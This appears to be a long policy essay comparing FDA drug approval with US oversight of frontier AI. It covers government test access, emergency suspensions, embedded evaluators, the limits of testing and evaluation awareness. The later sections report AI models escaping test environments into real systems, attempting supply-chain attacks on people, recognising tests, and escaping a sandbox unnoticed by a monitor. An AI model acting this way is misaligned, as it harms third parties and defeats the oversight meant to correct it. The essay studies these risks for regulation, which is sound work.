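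The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Review before release matters more for these than for closed models because no directive can recall copies that people have already downloaded. With Fable 5, the government could at least correct a mistake after launch.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might pick up ideas. But it could explain which companies should submit a model, who reviews it and what happens after a bad result without revealing the tests. Because the FDA had published its vaccine standard, the public could see what President Trump was attacking before the 2020 election. If officials relaxed the unpublished AI threshold for a favoured company, outsiders could not tell.

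Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling". The Center for American Progress worried that a president could use early access to reward political allies. It offered no evidence that this had happened, but the possibility is hard to rule out when the list of trusted partners is secret.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which is the opposite of rolling review. Testing a nearly finished model means the results will apply to the version that people use. But testers may discover a serious problem days before the planned launch, when the company has the least time to fix it and the most to lose from a delay. OpenAI's month of briefings before the GPT-5.6 preview was closer to rolling review.

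The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that happen before a model's release. This gap became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Drug companies must report life-threatening reactions in their trials to the FDA within days. The EU requires providers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

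### Evaluators inside the companies

A government tester may see a model for at most 30 days, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model from training to release.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried a limited version of this in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR used the access to assess whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. It also stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

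Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR had started as one of these evaluators. The company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can read that material and tell the public what they conclude.

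Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

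Embedded evaluators see evidence early, as regulators do in a rolling review, and, like a trial's independent committee, they leave the decision to others. But a rolling review ends in a decision on whether the company may sell the product, whereas Anthropic can release a model even after reading a critical report from METR.

A month before the details came out, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. He also quoted METR's disclosure of connections that might require an accountant to give up an audit: some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them.

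The right to publish addresses part of this criticism. An evaluator who can publicly report a broken promise has some power over the company, even without a bank supervisor's authority. But that power depends on continued access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a damaging report, the only consequence for the company would be harm to its reputation.

Funding for evaluators raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The FDA also takes fees from the companies it reviews, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't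 hire another regulator to replace it.

### An accord with deadlines

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection: internal controls on what their models can do, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves.

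It originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

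These deadlines look a little like BioNTech's obligations under its conditional approval, but BioNTech had to provide evidence about a particular product and could have lost its licence if it didn't. The AI companies' deadlines are for teams, plans and meetings, and the companies can keep releasing models if they miss a deadline.

Stan also noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its December commitment by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release nine more models in a year, and the accord would not require an audit of any of them first.

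### What is missing, and two bills

A drug company knows that it has to apply and what standard it must meet. It can usually expect reasons for the decision, and it may have to provide more evidence afterwards. The American AI practices have few of these features.

| Practice | Nearest medical mechanism | Published standard | Duty to submit | Published reasons | Later evidence owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
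| 30-day government access | FDA check before a first human trial | No | No | No | No |
| Fable 5 suspension | Pause or revocation | No | No | No | Anthropic promised to share new jailbreaks and safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Emergency authorization for limited recipients | No | No | No | OpenAI promised fuller test results at general release |
| Embedded evaluators | Rolling review and a trial's independent committee | No | No | Evaluators publish their findings | Depends on continued access |
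| White House accord | Dated obligations after conditional approval | Four general commitments | No | No | No test results |

None of these practices requires developers to submit their models. Voluntary access may fail when it matters, because a company that suspects its model would do badly has the strongest reason to withhold it. The threat of another export control directive may keep the big developers cooperating for now, but that depends on who is in the White House and how they view a particular company.

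A pending bill from Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the government access to new models 45 days before release, Roll Call reported on 29 September. That period is longer than OpenAI's average gap between releases and roughly equal to Google's, so testers would often receive a new model before they had finished with the last one. They would need enough staff to test several models at once, or a rule that let minor updates through more quickly.

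The FRONTIER Act, also pending, provides for emergency orders, which could put a suspension like Fable 5's on firmer legal ground. The Center for American Progress sees the bill as an early attempt to deal with the problem. The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants any restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it. Court review seems especially important for orders that take effect at once, because a company with 90 minutes to comply has no time to make its case beforehand.

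## Is there an emergency that would justify releasing AI on less evidence?

The argument for emergency use authorization is that when people are dying without a product, waiting for better evidence also causes deaths. This was hard to dismiss in December 2020, when two to three thousand Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day while the FDA reviewed Pfizer's vaccine. Opponents of an FDA for AI make a similar argument, but the harm from delaying an AI model is much harder to measure. US law bans drugs until the FDA permits them but lets companies release AI models unless the government steps in, so officials have used emergency powers over AI to stop releases rather than to speed them up.

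### What a day's delay costs

The economist Alex Tabarrok made the case for speed in *The Simple Math of FDA Delay* (Marginal Revolution, 2020). If 2,000 people die each day and a vaccine could prevent all of those deaths from its first day, a one-day delay means 2,000 more deaths. Tabarrok argued that a slow rollout doesn't change this total, in reply to many people who objected that a short delay would matter less because the first doses would reach only a few people. If the vaccine saves 1,000 people on its first day and 2,000 on every later day, a one-day delay pushes the whole sequence back, so the day lost is one at the end, when the vaccine would have saved 2,000 people.

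The same reasoning works when daily deaths vary. Suppose *d(t)* people would die on day *t* without a vaccine, and the vaccine protects a share *c(t)* of them by then. A one-day delay then causes additional deaths equal to the sum of *d(t)* × [*c(t)* − *c(t − 1)*] over all days. If *d(t)* is constant, this sum equals the daily deaths times the share of people the vaccine eventually protects. If a third of those at risk never get vaccinated, the delay causes a third fewer deaths.

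The result also depends on whether a rollout that starts late can catch up. Companies were making doses before authorization, and if the supply of doses limited vaccination more than clinic capacity did, a stockpile built up during the review could be given out quickly afterwards. Tabarrok accepted that this would weaken his conclusion but doubted that it applied, because he thought that millions of doses had been ready since late October and that people get better at distributing a vaccine with practice.

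Tabarrok calculated that the 21 days between Pfizer's application and its authorization led to 42,000 to 63,000 deaths. Another economist, Garett Jones, estimated that releasing the vaccine a few weeks sooner would probably have prevented 100,000 deaths or more. The journalist Brendan Borrell disputed this in an Atlantic article, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022) and Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022). Jones's figure assumes a delay of six to eight weeks, but Borrell doubted that the FDA could have cut more than a week from its review of the first mRNA vaccine. Nobody knew how many doses Pfizer could have supplied in October. In Tabarrok's model, a one-week delay leads to 14,000 to 21,000 deaths. The real figure was probably lower, since many people never took the vaccine,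 but it could still have been in the thousands.

### What the FDA did with three weeks

Marty Makary, then at Johns Hopkins University and later the FDA commissioner behind the two-month reviews, claimed his research team could have reviewed Pfizer's data in hours. According to Hot Air (2020), the FDA answered that, unlike other regulators, it did not "just look at the company's tables". Its staff were working almost around the clock on thousands of pages of trial and manufacturing data.

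Even if the reviewers had read faster, they would have had to wait for a public meeting of the FDA's outside advisers. On 20 November, the day Pfizer applied, FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2020) announced that the meeting would take place on 10 December. The agency authorized the vaccine the day after the meeting. In *Remarks by Dr. Hahn to the National Academy of Medicine Town Hall* (2020), Commissioner Stephen Hahn hoped that such openness would reassure the public. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, argued that a less careful review would make hesitant people even more reluctant to be vaccinated.

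Tabarrok called this reasoning "deadly and wrong" in Marginal Revolution's *Don't Delay a Vaccine to Allay Fear* (2020). He doubted that a few more weeks of review would persuade people who still believe vaccines cause autism despite dozens of good studies. A long review might even frighten others by suggesting that the decision was difficult. But he was not arguing for skipping the trial. In August, before there were any efficacy results, he had thought the case for early vaccination was weak for most people.

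He may be right that the meeting won over few sceptics. In the Project On Government Oversight's *Hearing Without Listening*, Kim Witczak, a patient advocate who sat on another FDA committee, said the meeting might have been "a dog and pony show for the public". But public review makes it harder for officials to approve a product under political pressure, and the FDA had held no such meeting for hydroxychloroquine or convalescent plasma.

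Some people could have received the vaccine before it was authorized for everyone. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, suggested in *Don’t wait for FDA’s approval; roll out vaccines now* that volunteers could get it as an extension of the phase 3 trials. Borrell described a "compassionate use" programme through which doctors could have prescribed it to nursing-home residents while the trials continued. Either would have helped some of the people with the most to gain, without lowering the standard for everyone else.

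### What a delay costs in AI

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that delaying AI releases can do harm, just as delaying drug approvals can. It argues that people blame the FDA when a drug does harm but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting. The FDA first approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. AI can help doctors read scans, speed up drug discovery and find software flaws, so holding up one general-purpose model might do more damage than holding up one drug. The article also notes that models often last only 10 to 15 months. A 30-day delay would take up about 7 to 10 percent of that time.

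The comparison overstates the harm of delay, because AI users can usually use an earlier model while they wait. Before December 2020, Americans outside the trials had no Covid-19 vaccine, but anyone waiting for GPT-5.5 could use GPT-5.4, which was seven weeks old. They missed only the improvement between the two models. If every model came out 30 days late and development otherwise continued at the same pace, users would stay a month behind without falling further behind. An EUA requires that there be no adequate approved alternative, and few AI releases would meet that requirement.

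A month could matter a great deal in cybersecurity. If attackers will soon have a model that is good at finding software flaws, defenders need one first. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, thought that other American companies were close to matching Mythos 5 and that Chinese ones might not be far behind. This is a reason to give defenders early access, much as Cowen wanted to give volunteers the vaccine. It doesn't justify a general release on less evidence, because attackers would get the model at the same time as defenders.

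Rasser also worried that an unpredictable shutdown of an American model might drive customers to Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. During the 18 days that the government kept Fable 5 offline, the legal technology company Legion told a court that losing access was making its business less viable. That harm is serious, but it came from a sudden shutdown rather than a planned review. Rasser supports a mandatory 30-day review before release, because companies could plan for it and do much of it alongside their own tests.

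Some of the urgency to release AI comes from competition, since companies often rush because their competitors do. A virus, by contrast, spreads no faster when vaccine companies hurry. A rule that delayed all AI developers by 30 days would leave their relative positions unchanged, though the public would lose a month of progress. Foreign developers outside the rule could still catch up, but a month would change who was ahead only if the lead were already very short.

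An AI release can also harm people who had no say in it. Someone offered an emergency vaccine gets a fact sheet and can refuse the vaccine, but a hospital can't opt out of an attack by criminals using an AI model. Carpenter and Ezell describe AI risks as "potentially transmissible" and see deep uncertainty about the harms, which makes it hard to weigh benefits against risks as an EUA requires.

An emergency that justified early release would therefore have to be quite specific. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, existing models cannot find a fix, and an unfinished model can. It would be reasonable to let the hospitals' security teams use it before testing is complete. A competitor's launch next week would not justify releasing the model to everyone.

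### Who has to produce the evidence

Because the defaults differ, missing evidence has opposite effects on a drug and an AI model.

| | Drugs in the US | Frontier AI in the US | High-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No sale before approval | Release unless the government intervenes | No sale before an assessment |
| What emergency power does | Permits use | Restricts release | Permits use |
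| Who needs evidence to change the default | The company | The government | The company |
| If nobody has the evidence | The drug stays off the market | The model stays on the market | The system stays off the market |

A drug company must run trials before it can sell anything, but an AI developer can sell a model without looking for its dangers. A developer that does look hard may give the government grounds to restrict its model. Developers also hold most of the evidence the government needs. A power to restrict models will therefore work poorly unless developers also have a duty to test them and share the results.

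The June directive reversed the default for one company, Anthropic. Once the company needed a licence, it had to show that the jailbreak was not serious, but nobody had told it what evidence would be enough. A commenter on Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* called this "the recall power with none of the approval half".

Article 46 of the EU AI Act contains an emergency power closer to an EUA. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which normally need an assessment before sale. A national authority may temporarily allow a specific system onto the market while that assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as protecting lives or key infrastructure. Other member states and the European Commission have 15 days to object. Police and civil protection agencies can start using a system before asking for permission, but if the authority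 refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

The European power relaxes the procedure more than the standard. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, but the FDA can authorize a drug that only "may be effective". The power also applies to systems with particular uses, so it would not let a developer release a new frontier model early for every purpose.

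### Restrictions without reasons

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval for AI but considers the current American arrangement worse in some ways. In July 2026 it complained that nobody knew what had made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It argued that an approval system set up by Congress would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas the White House had created "a licensing system in disguise" in which companies had to negotiate in private. The Foundation for American Innovation suspected that the administration did not know what would make officials comfortable with a release.

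Cato also argued that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had let the government test the model before release. The case suggests that a company can cooperate and still lose its product overnight, which is more awkward for the voluntary system.

Courts have not settled how much the government must show before it acts in a hurry. The closest rulings come from a dispute over the Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had argued in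 a four-page justification that Anthropic might switch off or alter its model during a military operation. The government did not ask Anthropic about this, and the company could have explained that it has no access to the model once the military has installed it. Lin held that, without real urgency, the government should have given the company notice, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing.

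On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one and rejected Anthropic's claim that it had been denied due process (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In an April order, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same court had called the question of what makes a security interest urgent enough for shortened procedures novel and difficult. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

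Legion dropped its suit over the Fable 5 directive after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. No court ruled on the directive in that case. An emergency order can cause harm and end before a judge can consider it, so the right to sue is not enough. The government should have to put its reasons in writing while the order is in force.

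Rasser proposes a law that would require this. A new agency, built around CAISI, would have 72 hours to check a claim of an acute threat. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to get independent validation and publish a written determination within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government, an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review it. The response would also have to fit the danger:

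- for a narrow jailbreak, a patch and monitoring
- for a moderate increase in what attackers can do, narrower access and better logging
- for a dangerous ability with safeguards that people can bypass, temporary restrictions
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order and a classified review.

The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The 72-hour check might have, because testers could have tried the same technique on older models. If they had confirmed Anthropic's finding that eight other models could produce the same result, the case would have belonged at the bottom of Rasser's scale, and customers could have kept using Fable 5 while Anthropic fixed the safeguard.

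Seventy-two hours is too short to evaluate a model from scratch. Rasser answers that the agency would only check a specific claim against results it already had from testing before release. That works only if developers have to submit their models and the agency has enough people to test them, and CAISI has about 30 staff.

### When every release is urgent

The use of emergency powers tends to expand. According to Hahn, by early December 2020 the FDA had issued more than 300 EUAs during the pandemic, over ten times as many as in all previous public health emergencies combined. Most of the growth reflected a real emergency, but some authorizations from earlier outbreaks are still in force more than a decade later.

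AI could reach that point sooner, because one release can be used to justify the next. Suppose a company releases a model that is good at finding software flaws. A competitor can then argue that defenders urgently need its better model, and a third company can cite that model to make the same argument for its own. Each claim might be true, but if a regulator accepted them all, ordinary review would disappear. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a model about every three weeks, so a 30-day emergency would rarely end before the next one began.

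Officials can also overstate an emergency to block a release. Each new flagship model is usually more capable than the last, so a government that wants to block one can nearly always point to a new danger. *Out of Control* raises the concern that companies would hold back useful models if they could not predict when the government might intervene.

To keep the exception narrow, the law could require officials to name a specific threat that does not arise from the race between developers, and to show why existing models cannot deal with it. Permissions and restrictions should both expire on a fixed date, and any renewal should require new evidence. Congress dropped a similar time limit for drug emergencies in 2013.

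A developer that uses an emergency release should also have to finish the tests it skipped before it can ask for another. At OpenAI's recent pace, a developer would have about 40 days to finish them before its next release. If it couldn't, the next model would have to go through the ordinary review.

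## Can AI tests supply the evidence that a fast review needs?

Developers can run thousands of tests on an AI model overnight, while a drug company has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. This speed is the best reason to hope that a review of AI models could be both quick and careful. But quick tests only help if they predict what a model will do after release, and many models can now distinguish tests from real use. Even without that problem, a model that passes every test can still have a higher rate of rare failures than most people would guess.

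### The conditions behind drug approval

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell examined the conditions that approval regulation needs to work and how far frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines a new drug, and patients in a trial take the same molecule | Developers and customers can keep changing a model |
| Known firms | High costs and patents make drug developers easy to identify | The main developers are known, but cheaper methods could bring in many small ones |
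| Measurable risks | Researchers know most of the likely harms and can estimate how often they occur | Nobody can list all the harms or give them reliable probabilities |
| Observable testing | Companies must register a drug before human trials, and outside scientists help run them | Developers test in private and have reasons to share little |
| Enforceable bans | Insurers, doctors and police make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely | A developer might train a model in secret or abroad |

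Liver damage is a measurable drug risk. Many drugs strain the liver, so doctors have studied the problem for decades and know how to detect it and what it leads to. AI risks have no comparable record of study. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators run on banks, which can only cover disasters that someone has thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these tests did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of choosing the harshest rule because someone can imagine a catastrophe.

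A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody. An unreleased AI model can still do harm if someone steals its weights, so a review just before release may come too late. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should also approve large training runs or data centres.

Close supervision can take many people. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while CAISI has about 30 staff.

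Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk as the two biggest obstacles, but they don't conclude that approval is impossible. American drug regulators also started without the power to block new drugs, and drug-testing methods improved over the following decades. European regulators long had weaker standards, but they moved towards the American standards instead of weakening them. Lighter AI rules, such as a duty to register models and report tests, could similarly help regulators learn how to define a model and which tests work. An earlier draft by Carpenter (2024), *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that AI rules may also be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make it less risky to experiment with them.

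The weakness of this approach is that learning takes time. It took most of a century in drug regulation, and Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from.

### What has changed since 2024

The product under review is also hard to identify. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest Fable and Mythos are one model, as their predecessors were. Testers may also see a different version from the one customers get. METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on release day, 9 November, but they were 47 days old and came from an early snapshot. A reviewer would have to decide whether those results still applied to the finished model.

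The condition that regulators know who the firms are has held up best. Six companies signed the White House accord, and if they form the internal safety teams they promised, a regulator will have someone to deal with at each company. Carpenter and Ezell pointed out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice an unreported attempt. This helps less with companies abroad.

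Developers still describe catastrophic risk in words. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the report on the model's tests, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low rather than very low". The company had become less certain after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He called such marginal judgements "a function of vibes" and wanted to know what score would have triggered Anthropic's next biological threshold, though he agreed that the model had not reached it. A drug company with no stated pass mark would also struggle to persuade a sceptic, even if its drug was fine.

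Outsiders can observe more testing than in 2024, but they still depend on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR signed off on the final text.

A developer may not know what happened in its own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of model activity) for unauthorized access to real systems and found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It came across the missing transcripts while collecting material for METR, which is an argument for outside scrutiny.

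Bans on public release have made the least progress. The US order on AI rules out compulsory approval, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is "not seeking to mandate requirements", according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI also warns that risks now appear earlier, during development. In July, for example, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's own tests, which a ban on public release would not have prevented.

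### What a perfect score proves

If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, provided *n* is large. A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing every test. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, the solution is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

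| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The same limit applied to Pfizer's vaccine trial, which recorded no anaphylaxis but could rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 6,300, about 14 times the actual rate. An AI developer can run many more tests than a drug trial has volunteers, so in theory it can rule out much lower failure rates.

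The calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests, but attackers deliberately try requests unlike those in the tests. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 3,000 varied attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. The attacker can then repeat the request that worked and share it with others. When the UK government published *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system that AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way, but the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The time an expert needs to break a safeguard is a more useful measure than the safeguard's score on a fixed list of requests.

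Similar tests also provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and makes 100 small variations of each. If a model always passes or fails all the variations of a scenario together, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 30. If the model passes them all, its highest plausible failure rate is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

A simple rate can be far off, as Anthropic's four incidents show. After finding the fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which would suggest a rate of one in 120 million. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access and a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In the first batch of 141,000 transcripts, where Anthropic thought internet access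 was possible, the rate was one in 47,000, or about 2,500 times as high. A regulator could learn little from either rate about the next mistake of a different kind.

Testers may also record a perfect score because they missed failures. AISI built an automated monitor to count attempts by models to cheat in its tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that the monitor might miss some. If a monitor catches 80 percent of failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 800.

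### Models that recognize tests

Unlike drugs, many AI models can detect fairly well whether they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which were from tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.50. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

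A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The UK's AISI studied this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. In one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model may not have concluded that it was being evaluated, and the figure would matter less if it had the same suspicion in ordinary use. But a regulator could hardly assume that the model behaved as it would with a real customer.

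A model's output does not reliably show whether it has recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that, in AISI's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned the possibility of a test in 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for the older Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. A reviewer who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that test awareness was falling.

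It is harder to say how much test recognition changes behaviour. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they trust. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its human targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that real people would suffer, so mistaking the targets for simulations can't fully explain its behaviour. The paper recommends that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

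XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized that they were being tested. Better training would give a regulator a reason to approve a model, but if the model recognized the test, the regulator would have reason to ignore the result.

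Anthropic's own measurements don't settle whether AI tests can supply this evidence. Anthropic examined signals inside Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a reviewer could correct for a bias of known size and direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

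Medicine has no exact counterpart to this problem, because a drug acts on the liver in the same way inside a trial and outside it. The people in a trial can still affect its results. Participants may take their pills more carefully than other patients, and doctors may see the improvement they hope for, so researchers use placebos and hide from both who received what. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel, since their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. But engineers designed the software to do this, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

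Unlike drug researchers, AI researchers can strengthen or suppress the signals inside a model that represent "this is a test" and see whether its behaviour changes. Several groups have done this, and the size and direction of the effect varied between models. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers often don't have.

Reading a model's written reasoning is easier but is becoming less informative. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. In another test, AISI told models to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. A version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models.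 It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent overall. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

### What quick tests do well

Test recognition matters less when testing what a model *can* do. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test has that ability, whether or not it recognized the test. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may have held back or lacked the right tools. Cybersecurity suits this kind of test because software can check whether an attack worked.

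Evaluators still need to treat successes with some care, because models sometimes cheat. AISI once gave a model a cyber task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's test systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

AI tests are much faster than drug trials because developers can run them on many copies of a model at once. If each test takes an hour, 3,000 tests would take 125 days one after another but only 30 hours on 100 copies. Researchers can't divide the follow-up period of a drug trial this way. Developers can also give an old model and a new one the same tasks. They can rerun every test after fixing a fault, as long as they report every attempt and not only the one that passed. If the test environment is secure, they can test situations too dangerous for human volunteers.

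A quick test can show whether a model is a big jump from the last one, but it may not show how much the model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR judged that its progress was roughly in line with the existing trend. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to answer confidently.

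### Tests that still take people weeks

The slowest tests measure what people can do with a model's help. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

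These are the graders' opinions, and a stronger study would give other teams the same task without the model. If the graders are right, those teams would need about three weeks to catch up. Recruiting specialists, preparing a safe scenario and grading the work would take more time. Computing power can't shorten the study much, because its subjects are people.

Other human work is slow too. People spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and METR found that someone has to write harder tasks when models become too capable for the old ones. Investigating a bad result can take even longer. For example, AISI published its study of the July incident in late October.

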